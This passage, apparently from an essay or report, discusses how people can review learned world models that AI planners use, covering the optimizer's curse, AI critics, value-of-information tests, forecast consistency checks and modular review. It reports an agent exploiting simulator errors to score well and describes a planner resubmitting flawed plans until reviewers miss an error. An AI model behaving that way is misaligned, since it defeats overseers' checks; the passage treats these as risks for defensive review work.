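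Real plans differ in quality, which weakens the effect because a truly better plan is more likely to win on its merits. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. With a gap of one standard deviation between neighbours, the expected disappointment falls from 0.85 to 0.54, and the best option wins 73% of the time. With a gap of three it is only 0.07. (The original paper had put the figure for a gap of one at 0.22, so the curse is more persistent than they first thought.)

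Shared errors also weaken the effect. If the model is wrong about the weather, it may be wrong about every route by the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged. When the errors of any two plans have a correlation of 0.75, the extra overestimate due to selection is half as large. But a world model's errors may well have heavier tails than a normal distribution, with a few predictions wildly wrong, and then the winning plan can be much worse than these figures imply.

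Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which moves each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, moving less reliable estimates further. This works well when people know roughly how large the errors are. It does not help much with a mistake that nobody suspects, such as the rule that ignored the combined weight of two lorries.

For a safety specification, rare large errors matter more than typical ones. Suppose that one plan in 100,000 is unacceptable but looks excellent because of a mistake in the model. A random sample of 3,000 plans has a 97% chance of containing none of these. Such a sample correctly shows that these plans are rare, but a planner that scores a million plans will come across about ten, and it will choose one of them if the mistake makes them look better than everything else.

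A low error rate among links is not very reassuring even without this selection. If 0.1% of links are wrong and a plan relies on 300 links picked at random, there is a 26% chance that at least one of them is wrong.

Researchers who train agents inside learned simulators call this problem model exploitation. For example, in *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a neural network to simulate a video game in which monsters throw fireballs at the player, then trained an agent entirely inside the simulation. The agent found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from shooting. In the least random version of the simulator, it survived an average of 2,086 out of a possible 2,100 time steps, but in the real game it averaged 193, slightly fewer than an agent that moved at random.

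That simulator might well have passed a spot check. It was trained on random play and was presumably most accurate there, whereas the agent's training led it to the situations where the simulator was wrong. This is only one game and a small network by today's standards. But even with a better simulator, the agent would still be rewarded for exploiting any remaining error that raises the predicted score.

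### Weighting the sample, or waiting for the plan

Reviewers could sample links with probability proportional to their stake, meaning the harm a link might cause if it were wrong, just as auditors of company accounts often choose invoices with probability proportional to their value. If S is the total stake of all links and W is the total stake of the wrong ones, each draw hits a wrong link with probability W/S. After n draws that find no wrong links, the rule of three gives W ≤ 3S/n. With 3,000 such draws, this bound is 0.1% of the total stake.

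This is a clear improvement if the stakes are right, since reviewers care more about bounding harm than about bounding the number of errors. But somebody has to assign ten million stakes. The haulage firm's rule about single lorries would probably have received a low stake, because the bridge had held 50,000 times. And if the world model itself supplies the stakes, an error in a stake can keep reviewers from finding an error elsewhere in the model.

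Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, develops a related design for evaluating AI systems. An AI judge rates every item, and people rate only a sample, drawn more heavily from the kinds of item on which the AI's ratings are harder to predict. This design weights the sample by uncertainty rather than by stakes, and a review could reasonably use both.

Another reply is to check the predictions and links behind a plan after the planner has chosen it. This deals directly with the optimizer's curse, because reviewers examine the chosen plan rather than the average one. If the plan relies on 300 links, they may be able to check them all instead of sampling. Finding those links is a separate problem, covered in the section on reviewing only the parts a plan depends on.

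Checking after the planner has chosen a plan has two drawbacks. Reviewers must repeat the check for each plan, which gives up much of the advantage of reviewing one model for thousands of plans. The planner can also keep offering flawed plans until reviewers miss an error. Suppose the highest-ranked plans all depend on errors, reviewers notice 60% of these errors, and the planner offers its next-best plan after each rejection. The chance that a bad plan gets through within three attempts is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. Reviewers should therefore treat a rejection as evidence against the model, correct the model before planning resumes, and become more suspicious as rejections accumulate.

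### AI critics that point to errors

The most promising reply is to have AI systems search for the errors. A critic, an AI system used to find mistakes, could read all ten million links and show a person one suspected error at a time. The person would only have to judge whether each error is real, which is often much easier than finding it. For example, someone who would never have thought of convoys can quickly see that two 18-tonne lorries weigh 36 tonnes.

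Critics have become good at finding mistakes in code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 code changes from open-source projects, each with a bug that a person later confirmed. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time and cost about $3 per review. An agent using the best model from five months earlier named it 47.7% of the time. The rate is probably higher by now.

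Yang and colleagues also report that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the bugs in their benchmark. This figure depends heavily on how they built it. Human reviewers had caught about half of the bugs before the change went in, so the human score is 50% by construction. The benchmark also contains no bugs that everybody missed, and it does not measure how many of the agent's other comments were false alarms.

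The agents did worse on large changes and on bugs that were not visible in the changed lines alone. On two large proprietary codebases, where reviewers need more knowledge of the project, detection fell by up to 25.5%. The agents also sometimes relied on misleading comments or descriptions. Many errors in a world model would likewise be hard to spot without wider context, because a link about a port or a hospital can look sensible to anyone who doesn't know the relevant local fact.

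*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments in which AI models reviewed code for planted bugs. Each experiment used five short functions with one bug apiece. Some of the bugs were errors only by the conventions of a profession. For example, one function made an aircraft maintenance check due only when flight hours and flight cycles had both passed their limits, when either should have been enough. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on how visible the error was without specialist knowledge and on the reviewer's model family. Five functions is a very small sample, but the range suggests using reviewers from several families, preferably excluding the family of the model that wrote the world model.

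Scientific papers are perhaps a closer comparison, since their claims are about the world. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) summarises a study in which 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of 82 papers from the Nature family of journals. On a combined measure of correct, important and well-supported criticisms, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the top-rated human review scored 48.2%. But the AI's individual criticisms were less often correct, and AI reviews overlapped much more with each other than human ones did, so ten copies of the same AI reviewer may find little more than one would.

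The scientists' comments in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) show both the value of AI critics and a risk in using them. Several scientists were impressed that the AI had read the authors' code, and one remarked that a human reviewer would not have opened it. For two criticisms, however, the expert's note reads "I checked the validity of this item using Claude Code." That may have been a good way to check, but the expert was relying on one AI system to confirm another's criticism.

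People also tend to stop looking where the critic has found nothing. Tufano and colleagues gave some developers a GPT-4 review to start with, which named an average of 42% of the problems planted in the code. The developers' finished reviews named a median of 50%, the same as reviews written without help. They kept 89% of GPT-4's points and concentrated on the lines it had flagged. Developers given a review that listed every planted problem usually reported them all. Neither kind of review saved the developers time.

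A person who starts from an automated critic's list finds roughly what the critic found. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing people the automated review only after they have submitted their own. Reviewers can do this for a spot check of 3,000 links but not for ten million.

People are not very good at noticing when an AI is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) took questions on which a small model, GPT-5-mini, was unsure, and showed people its two most likely answers with explanations. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the 37.7% the AI scored alone. People improved mainly by adopting the AI's correct answers, and did not improve significantly where it was wrong. The participants were not specialists, so experts reviewing their own subject might do better.

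*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found that reading arguments for both possible answers before talking to an AI made participants more accurate on the questions the AI had got wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people who researched an AI's answers online became more confident in those answers even when they were wrong. These results suggest that a critic should argue both for and against a link, and that a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that the link is right.

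Whether people can keep up with a critic depends on how many false alarms it raises and how quickly a person can check each flag. Suppose that 10,000 of the ten million links are wrong, and that a critic flags 70% of them along with 1% of the correct links. It would raise about 107,000 flags, and only 6.5% of them would be real errors. At eight hours each, checking the flags would take about 430 working years. If the critic also gave evidence that let a person decide in ten minutes, checking them would take about nine working years.

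Critics help most when they have access to the facts that make a link wrong, when a person can confirm the error from evidence that does not come from the critic, and when false alarms are rare. Even in this favourable example, 3,000 wrong links would remain. The fact that a critic doesn't flag a link means little until people know how often it misses errors. Critics therefore work best together with random samples: people use the critic to remove errors, then check a fresh random sample to estimate how many are left.

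### A model small enough to check in full

There is no sampling uncertainty if people can check every part of the model. In *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) built AI agents that work in a simulated company's computer system, where an action can have side effects that the system does not report. For example, registering a piece of equipment can change its recorded cost. The agents work out the rules behind these side effects by experiment and record them in a ledger.

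With four different language models, the final ledgers held 9, 10, 15 and 20 rules. The researchers compared all 54 by hand with the hidden rules that the simulation follows and found 49 fully correct. The other five described the right mechanism but gave conditions that were too narrow or too broad. One covered only draft articles, although the real rule applied more widely.

The researchers checked all 54 rules and found none wrong, so the ledgers contained no wrong rules unless the researchers made a mistake. If these rules had been a random sample from a much larger model, the same result would have given an upper bound of 5.6% on the error rate. The small ledgers were also useful. When the researchers removed the rules from one of the agents, the share of test tasks it completed safely fell from 75% to 40%.

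The researchers had an answer key, though, which nobody has for a port or an epidemic. They also judged only the rules in the ledgers, so an agent was not penalized for failing to discover a hidden rule.

Ten experts working full-time for a year, at eight hours per link, could check about 2,500 links once. If each expert notices 60% of errors, catching at least 95% takes four independent readers per link, which reduces the total to about 600 links. Even 600 is optimistic because reviewers tend to miss the same errors.

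## Testing the predictions a decision turns on

Experts can check only a few links thoroughly, so they should start with the ones that could change what people do. A targeted test is one chosen because its result could change a decision. Decision theorists measure the benefit of such a test by its value of information, which is how much better people can expect to do if they see the result before they choose. If they would choose the same plan whatever the result, the test has no value for that decision, however uncertain the prediction is.

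### What a test is worth

Suppose a city has to repair a river bridge. It can close the whole bridge for three weeks, or close one lane at a time for ten weeks. Closing the whole bridge is cheaper unless the diverted traffic jams the ring road, and the city's world model gives an 80% probability that it won't.

| Plan | Cost if the ring road copes (80%) | Cost if it jams (20%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
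| Close the whole bridge | £1m | £5m | £1.8m |
| Close one lane at a time | £2m | £2m | £2m |

On these figures the city should close the whole bridge. Suppose, though, that it could first find out for certain whether the ring road would jam. If the road would not jam, the city would close the bridge and pay £1m. If it would, the city would switch to single lanes and pay £2m. The expected cost would fall from £1.8m to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = £1.2m, so the test is worth up to £600,000. Multiplying the 20% chance that the test changes the choice by the £3m saved when it does gives the same figure.

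Real tests are sometimes wrong. Suppose the city could close the bridge for one day as a trial, and the trial would produce a jam 90% of the time if the full closure would cause one, and 10% of the time if it wouldn't. A jam during the trial would raise the probability of a bad closure from 20% to 69%, and the city would switch. A clear day would lower it to under 3%. The expected cost with the trial is £1.34m, so the city should pay up to £460,000 for the trial.

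The two plans cost the same when the probability of a jam is 25%, and a weak test may be unable to move the estimate past that point, whatever its result. If a traffic survey predicted a jam 50% of the time when one was coming and 40% of the time when none was, a prediction of a jam would raise the probability only to 24%. The city would close the bridge anyway, so it should pay nothing for the survey. The city also has no reason to find out whether traffic would rise by 10% or 20% if the ring road can absorb either.

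These prices depend on the model's own probabilities, which is a serious weakness. If the model put the probability of a jam at 0.1%, even a perfect test would appear to be worth only £3,000, yet that could be the test the city most needs if the model is overconfident. Reviewers are safer asking how wrong a prediction would have to be to change the choice, and whether an error that large is believable. For a safety specification, a prediction is worth testing if a believable error in it would make an acceptable plan unacceptable. Because of the optimizer's curse, reviewers should ask this again about the leading plans after the search.

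### When a model is good enough for one decision

*Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns a similar comparison into a rule for AI agents. The agent has a default action, and its world model predicts another action would do better. Let S be the predicted gain from switching, B a bound on how far errors in the world model could distort that gain, and ξ a bound on the error from estimating it. The agent switches only if S − B − ξ > 0. If the gain looks promising but B is too large, the agent keeps its default and the world model is tested next.

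To set B, the researchers measure how far off the predictions were in earlier cases where they know the true gain. They then choose B so that the error exceeds B in no more than, say, 5% of comparable new cases.

They also prove that a model's general accuracy isn't enough to determine whether to trust it for a decision. When two actions are almost equally good, an arbitrarily small error can reverse their ranking. A model can also be completely wrong about the next state and still assign the right value to every way of acting, if its errors concern things that don't affect the outcome.

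The number of observations needed to confirm a gain grows with the inverse square of its size, so confirming a gain half as large takes four times as many. This is usually a minor problem when two plans are nearly equal, because choosing the worse one does little harm. It is a bigger problem when a plan is close to the limit in a safety specification.

Zhu and colleagues first tried the rule in artificial worlds with 16 states and four actions, where they could calculate the right answer. Over 11,520 requests, it reduced harmful use of the model from 5.10% to 0.30%. They then gave it to agents that have to call the right software tool with the right arguments. A language model trained as a world model proposed a revision to each call and predicted the consequences, and the rule decided whether to adopt it. For an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B, the average success rates on three benchmarks were:

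| How the agent used the world model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Ignored it | 63.5% |
| Adopted every revision | 50.8% |
| Followed the best rival rule | 80.1% |
| Followed Dual-Frontier | 91.6% |

With an agent built on Qwen3-8B, the lead over the best rival rule was also about 11 points.

These gains are large, but the guarantee has two weaknesses. It depends on new cases resembling the ones used to set B, and a planner that searches for unusual plans will tend to break that assumption. It also limits harmful switches as a share of all cases, including those in which the agent keeps its default. If the limit is 5% and the agent switches in 10% of cases, up to half of its switches could be harmful without violating the guarantee.

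### Planning with an untested model can be worse than having none

In the tool-calling experiment, the agent did worse when it adopted every revision than when it ignored the world model. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a toy software project with a backlog of work, bugs and "debt" (shortcuts that cause bugs later). A planner looked a few steps ahead in its world model and then acted in the real simulation, for 12 steps. Its score was the work shipped minus the bugs and half the debt.

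| What guided the actions | Score |
|---|---|
| The simulation's true rules | 7.5 |
| A program that a language model wrote and automatic checks accepted | 7.5 |
| A simple reactive rule, with no world model | 5.0 |
| Random choice | 3.8 |
| A language model that predicted each next state | 0.0 |

The score of 0.0 mixes false predictions with badly formatted ones, and nobody has separated them. When the software could not read the language model's reply as a state, it treated the action as having no effect, which could make a productive action look pointless. The language model was also small, with 7 billion parameters, and so slow that the planner looked two steps ahead with it instead of three. Schwoebel and colleagues think their conclusion stands regardless. That seems right as a warning about this planner, but the result is weak evidence of how well the best current models would do as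 simulators.

The 7.5 figure also needs careful interpretation. The researchers had written out the project's rules for the language model, which nobody can do for a city. When they supplied observed transitions instead of rules, the resulting programs got 43% of a set of test questions right. A program counted as "verified" if it ran, kept to some declared constraints and passed the tests it was given. When a smaller language model wrote the programs, they all passed these checks, though none was right in every branch.

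### Past data, small trials and short-run outcomes

How people can test a prediction depends on when and where its consequences show up.

| How to test it | Example from the bridge repair | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Against past data | Ring-road traffic during the last closure | Conditions may have been different |
| By a small trial | Close the bridge for a day | Drivers may react differently to three weeks |
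| By short-run outcomes | Next week's traffic on each road | Ordinary weeks reveal little about a closure |
| Only by carrying out the plan | Whether shops by the bridge survive | The answer comes too late |

Checking a prediction against past data is usually the easiest test. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, studied AI agents playing unfamiliar games whose rules they had to work out. One version had to write the rules as a program and revise it until it reproduced every recorded observation exactly. That version scored highest in all four main settings, sometimes narrowly, but it also had other help, so checking against past observations may not explain all of its advantage. Rodionov points out that a mismatch is concrete evidence of a mistake, but that reproducing every observation shows only that the program agrees with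 what has happened so far.

Reproducing test runs may not even show that the program contains the right rules. Schwoebel and colleagues built a predictor that looked up the most similar of 10,000 recorded transitions. It reproduced all eight test runs exactly, but correctly answered only 30% of questions designed to exercise each branch of the rules.

Reviewers therefore learn more from choosing their tests than from collecting more of the same data. In another of Schwoebel and colleagues' experiments, a program had to work out which of 108 possible rules governed the software project. It needed 11.2 observations on average when it picked the action that best separated the remaining candidates, and 14.7 when it acted at random. With random actions, it never found an answer within the budget for two of the five hidden rules, because the situation that would settle the question only arises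 when debt is high. The haulage firm's 50,000 single crossings were uninformative for the same reason.

Zhu and colleagues prove that when a planner does badly, records of its past behaviour may not be enough to determine whether the search or the world model was at fault, because the answer depends on actions that nobody tried. In 400 pairs of cases built to have identical records, attribution from the records was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Trying the missing action raised that to 100%.

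Small trials supply such missing actions, but they are a poor way to rule out rare harm. By the rule of three, showing by trial alone that the probability of harm is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without harm. Testing the mechanism behind the harm is often better. For example, engineers can measure in a day how much a bridge sags under a known load, rather than wait to see whether it collapses.

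### What forecasting tournaments show

Many short-run predictions prove true or false within weeks, so tournaments can score AI systems on large numbers of them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI bots on the forecasting site Metaculus. The professional team led by 0.26 points per question, and two equally good teams would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) came to a similar conclusion on another benchmark.

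AI forecasts are therefore a reasonable and cheap second opinion on a short-run prediction in a world model. Larger teams of bots aren't necessarily better, though. The team of all 274 bots scored 12 points per question below the professionals, much worse than the team of the best ten.

A good tournament score is much weaker evidence about a plan's effects. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that these scores only rank forecasters against each other, because a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are easy. A bot can match the professionals on a question that is nearly impossible for both.

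A more basic problem is that tournaments mostly test forecasts of what will happen, while a planner needs forecasts of what would happen if someone took a certain action. Suppose the city has only closed the bridge in August, when traffic is light. A forecaster who learns that the bridge is closed can correctly predict a quiet ring road, but a planner that uses the same pattern would wrongly predict that closing the bridge in November would make the ring road quiet.

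Conditional questions, such as how bad traffic will be if the city closes the bridge, only partly solve this. Nobody can score the answer if the bridge stays open. If the city does close it, it may have done so because it expected light traffic, which would make closures look less disruptive than they are. A randomised trial avoids this second problem because it chooses the closure days without regard to expected traffic.

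### Checking forecasts that nobody can score in time

When the outcome will come too late to inform the decision, people can still check whether a model's predictions are consistent with each other. If a model gives a 70% probability that the shops by the bridge will survive and a 50% probability that they won't, at least one of these is wrong, because the two should add up to 100%.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested GPT-4's forecasts for consistency. They found that GPT-4 could give conflicting probabilities for an event and its opposite, that rewording a question could change the answer, and that some forecasts that should have moved in one direction over time went back and forth. They also warn that the worst inconsistencies may turn up only in a deliberate search.

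Paleka and colleagues later proposed ten such checks, with questions about events up to 2028. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) explains their main measure as the smallest improvement that an adversary could guarantee by correcting the forecasts, whatever happens. Training on forecasting seems to help a little. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), such training reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's violations on this measure by 15% overall, though the model became less consistent about events and their opposites.

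*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) checks every implication of a set of forecasts at once. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens, and one exists exactly when the probabilities offered break the laws of probability. The researchers asked 15 language models for the probability that the next day's return on a share would fall in various ranges, then calculated the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked.

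In one case, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two ranges that don't overlap, which add up to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. Someone could buy a third of a unit on each separate range for 0.2611 in total and sell a third of a unit on the combined range for 0.2722. The payouts cancel whatever value the share takes, leaving a profit of about 0.011.

This profit also equals the smallest possible value for the largest error in the set. Because the true probabilities obey the laws, at least one forecast must differ from the true probability by 0.011 or more. Consistency checks can therefore prove that a model is wrong by at least a certain amount before any outcome is known, but they put no upper limit on the error. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150%. Those forecasts are coherent.

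The average profit ranged from 0.002 for the most coherent model to 0.199 for the least coherent, so the least coherent model's worst forecast in each set must have been off by about 20 percentage points on average. More coherent models were usually more accurate too (rank correlation 0.91). Forecasts became less coherent when the questions linked two shares or several days, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold. That is a bad sign for using language models as simulators, because plans usually depend on several events at once.

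An explicit model that calculates everything from a single probability distribution passes all these checks automatically, so passing them is no evidence that its links are true. Reviewers can instead compare independently written models. Schwoebel and colleagues did this with 30 programs and found that disagreement with the majority identified every error, with no false alarms. The comparison fails if most of the programs make the same mistake about an ambiguous rule, so it is better to use several model families, as with AI critics.

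### Good average accuracy and unseen storms

Every test so far is most informative about conditions like the ones tested. The clearest evidence of how badly a model can fail outside those conditions comes from weather forecasting. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained FourCastNet, a neural network, on weather records for 1979 to 2015 with the strongest tropical cyclones (categories 3 to 5) removed. They then tested it on 20 cyclones of category 5, the highest. For comparison, they trained other versions on all the data, and on data with the same number of samples removed at random but the strong cyclones kept.

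The version trained without strong cyclones was about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and cyclone paths, but it badly underestimated the category 5 storms. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all the forecasts from the other versions reached category 5, while every forecast from this version showed the storm weakening at first. When forecasts started from a cyclone already stronger than any in its training data, the model typically predicted weakening. Nothing in the output indicated that these forecasts were unreliable.

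A reviewer who relied on the usual scores would have approved both kinds of model. A planner deciding whether to evacuate a coast would then have received a forecast of a moderate storm.

When the researchers in the same study removed strong cyclones in only one ocean from the training data, the model still had some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found a real example in the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. Rainfall around the city reached 60 mm in 12 hours, but the maximum in the training data for that area was 33 mm. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, still predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead, while a third, FuXi, predicted less than 33 mm.

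The training data contained storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with at least as much rain. The researchers found no sign that the models had extrapolated from weaker rainfall near Dubai. They lacked the resources to retrain these models without the similar storms, so the evidence about the cause is less direct than for cyclones. Still, it suggests that reviewers could usefully ask whether the training data contains an equally extreme event with the same mechanism anywhere in the world. If a planner proposes something nobody has ever done, the data will often contain no such event.

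Newer weather models are much better at forecasting cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model, FGN, gave better probabilistic forecasts of cyclone positions than Europe's main physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms compared from 2025. Strong storms were not withheld from FGN's training data, so this doesn't overturn the earlier result, but it does show that a model can forecast extreme events very well when it has trained on enough of them. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a system, trained partly on a cyclone database, that predicts intensity better than specialised regional models.

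Even for these storms, the best model depends on the decision. Chalumeau and colleagues found that GenCast had better average scores around cyclones than FourCastNet 3, but underestimated peak winds by more for roughly the first six days. The peak matters to someone judging whether a roof will survive. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the rare storms that turn suddenly, which could matter most to people who thought their town was safe.

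The data used for testing can also be wrong. The standard reconstruction of past weather, which all these models were trained on, underestimates the strongest cyclone winds. A model that matched it exactly would get a perfect score and still underestimate those winds.

Reviewers of other learned simulators could copy the cyclone experiment by removing the most extreme examples of some kind of event from the training data, retraining, and testing on what they removed. This is expensive, and it shows whether the training method can extrapolate, not whether the finished model is right about events nobody has seen. But it is much more informative than holding back random examples, which would be mostly ordinary cases.

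Explicit models can do better here. When Schwoebel and colleagues made the quantities ten times larger, their program, written from the stated rules, answered every question correctly, while a trained neural network answered none correctly. But a program also extrapolates its rule to cases where the rule is no longer true, with no drop in confidence, as happened with the haulage firm's bridge rule and convoys.

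### When acting on a model changes what it learned

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised another objection to judging a policy by past patterns, now known as the Lucas critique. People's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do, so a change of policy can change the patterns the model learned. In the usual example, unemployment had often been low when inflation was high, which suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by letting inflation rise. But once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the benefit largely disappears.

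This can happen in ordinary conditions, so plenty of past data doesn't prevent it. Suppose a city back road has always had light traffic at eight in the morning. If a popular driving app starts sending people that way, drivers who know the area will learn to avoid it, and the old traffic counts will no longer predict which routes they choose.

Lucas's remedy was to model the things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the technology available to them. This is sensible in principle, but preferences are harder to observe than traffic, and a model of them may also be wrong.

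The critique applies strongly to links that summarise people's choices and hardly at all to physical ones such as the strength of steel. For each important link, reviewers can ask whether anyone would behave differently if they knew about the plan. If so, past data is weak evidence for the link, and a short trial may not be much better, because people need time to notice a change and adapt. The city's one-day closure might cause chaos that would disappear by the second week of a longer closure, or it might go smoothly because drivers put off their journeys until the next day.

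### Validating a driving simulator

All of these problems arise in simulators for self-driving cars. Such a simulator is a world model of the road that developers use to test driving software in situations too rare or dangerous to wait for in real traffic.

Developers can first start the simulator from a recorded situation and compare what follows with the recording. This works until the simulated car does something different from the real one. If it brakes a second earlier, the recorded car behind will carry on as before and may hit it. The simulator therefore needs a model of how other drivers react, and developers have to test that too, for instance by comparing how often simulated and real drivers brake hard or leave too small a gap. For a few dangerous situations, they can stage the same event on a closed track with a dummy pedestrian and compare stopping distances.

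Fatal crashes are too rare to provide much direct evidence, so developers may have to rely on near misses. That assumes the simulator correctly predicts how near misses relate to crashes, which is also worth testing. A simulator might correctly show which of two braking programs is safer, because many of its errors affect both equally, even if it is useless for estimating deaths per billion miles.

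Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* (July 2026) argues for the same approach to learned simulators in general. Anyone deploying a system that relies on a learned simulator should first establish that the simulator is valid for the intended use, because its errors can spread to every system trained or certified with it. The proposal calls for real-world evidence, measurements of how well results transfer to the real world, and safe behaviour in situations that the simulator left out or got wrong. It also covers who approved the evidence and who can stop deployment. These are good criteria, but the proposal deliberately sets no thresholds, so a company and its regulator could accept all of them and still disagree about whether a given simulator passes.

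Real-world evidence can also go out of date once the cars are on the road. If pedestrians learn that self-driving cars always stop, some may start stepping out in front of them, and recordings from before the cars arrived would not show this.

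## Dividing the model into parts that can be reviewed separately

A simulator for self-driving cars can have separate parts for the tyres, the sensors and the other drivers, so that different specialists can test each one. Reviewers could divide any explicit model in the same way. For example, they could split ten million links into 1,000 modules of 10,000 links each and give each module to people who know its subject, so nobody would have to understand the whole model. This works only if the modules affect each other through a few quantities that someone can list, and people disagree about how often the world can be divided that way.

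### What counts as a module

A module's interface is the set of quantities at its boundary. A division is sound if, given the values at the boundary, what happens inside the module is independent of what happens outside it. In symbols, P(inside | boundary, outside) = P(inside | boundary).

Suppose a city affects a hospital's operating theatres only through the electricity supply, deliveries and the number of patients who arrive. A surgeon can then review the theatre module by asking what happens for each combination of those three inputs, without knowing why a delivery was late. But if nurses also arrive late whenever the ring road jams, traffic affects the theatres in a way that those inputs don't include, and the surgeon's review will miss it.

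In an explicit model, a program can check in seconds whether any link bypasses the interface. If none does, the model divides at this boundary, but the city may not. Reviewers could test the city by predicting cancelled operations from the three boundary quantities and then adding ring-road traffic as a fourth. If the predictions improve, the interface is incomplete.

The interface also has to be small, because each extra yes-or-no quantity doubles the number of combinations that the team has to work through.

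### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Engineers who verify software and hardware often check modules separately and then combine the results, a method known as assume-guarantee reasoning. For each module they write down what it assumes about its inputs, and what it guarantees about its outputs if the assumption holds. With the haulage firm's model, this would go as follows:

1. The bridge module assumes that the total load never exceeds 30 tonnes, and guarantees that the bridge will hold. Structural engineers check that the guarantee follows from the assumption.
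2. The dispatch module assumes that the depot's scales are accurate, and guarantees that no lorry weighs more than 18 tonnes. Logistics experts check this without thinking about bridges.
3. Someone checks that the dispatch module's guarantee implies the bridge module's assumption.

It doesn't, because two lorries on the bridge weigh 36 tonnes. If the person at step 3 takes "load" to mean the weight of one lorry, both modules will be correct but the bridge will still collapse. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a similar mistake, when one program supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds and another assumed newton-seconds.

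The firm can repair its model by having the dispatch module also guarantee that only one of its lorries is on the bridge at a time. Even then, the bridge module's assumption fails if other firms use the bridge.

Assumptions can also be circular. Suppose a power station guarantees electricity as long as gas arrives, and the gas network guarantees gas as long as its compressors have electricity. Both guarantees can be true while both systems are off. Reviewers can break the circle by adding time to the guarantees. If each system runs this hour whenever the other ran in the previous hour, and both were running at the start, then both keep running. But this doesn't show that either would restart after a failure.

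Step 3 is the weak point of the method because neither team is responsible for it. The philosopher of science Johannes Lenhard notes in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity* (2016) that even independently validated modules could interact in unpredicted ways once connected.

### Why the world might divide

Thane Ruthenis, an independent AI alignment researcher, makes an ambitious case for dividing up the model in *Research Agenda* (2025). People can hold only a few things in mind at once, but they can still understand economies and living bodies by chunking, which means breaking the whole into parts, understanding each part, and then understanding the whole in terms of the parts. They can also work from the whole down to one part. To predict how a political crisis will affect a friend's job, you can think about the economy, then the friend's employer, then the job, and ignore every other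 company. Each step is "locally simple", meaning simple for someone who has taken the steps before it.

Ruthenis argues that dividing a model this way works because of how the world is structured, not only because of how minds work. On this view, the low-level parts of a system are independent of one another given its high-level state. This is the condition for a sound interface, with the high-level state as the boundary.

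Division also protects finished work. Lenhard retells Herbert Simon's parable of two watchmakers who build watches from 1,000 parts and whose unfinished assemblies fall apart whenever the telephone rings. Tempus adds one part at a time, so he has to start again after each call. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins those in tens, so he loses only the one he is working on. If there is a 1% chance of a call as each part is added, Tempus completes about one attempt in 23,000, while Hora completes 90% of his subassemblies and needs only 111 of them for a watch. A change in the world can undo a review as a call undoes an assembly. If the model is divided, when a supplier closes, reviewers have to recheck one module and can leave the others alone if its guarantees still hold.

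The success of chunking is weaker evidence that the world divides into parts than it looks, though, because people may have failed to understand, or even notice, whatever doesn't divide. *The Plan 2025 Update* (2025) discusses why nearly all technical diagrams, from circuits to dependency graphs, have the same format. One explanation it offers is that human minds can't keep track of many interacting causes at once. If so, the tidiness of these diagrams is partly due to our limits.

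### What Ruthenis had and had not worked out

Ruthenis wants to produce a readable world model by compression. A program would search for the shortest way to describe a large and varied body of data in a language people can read, such as Python. The shortest description would not state the same fact twice, so it would put whatever several parts share into a higher-level variable. It should also avoid opaque neural networks, because every parameter would add to its length.

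A reader could then pick any part of the model, trace its terms back to definitions in ordinary Python, and work forwards from those definitions. Ruthenis compares the effort to that of understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

In September 2025 the plan had three unsolved parts, at different stages:

| Problem | Status, according to Ruthenis |
|---|---|
| Learn a high-level variable from many samples of the low-level ones beneath it | Theory well developed |
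| Recognise a known high-level variable when it turns up in different data, as when a newspaper's front page covers new events each day | Understood in outline, not yet formalised |
| Sort raw data into samples that suit the first task | Only preliminary ideas |

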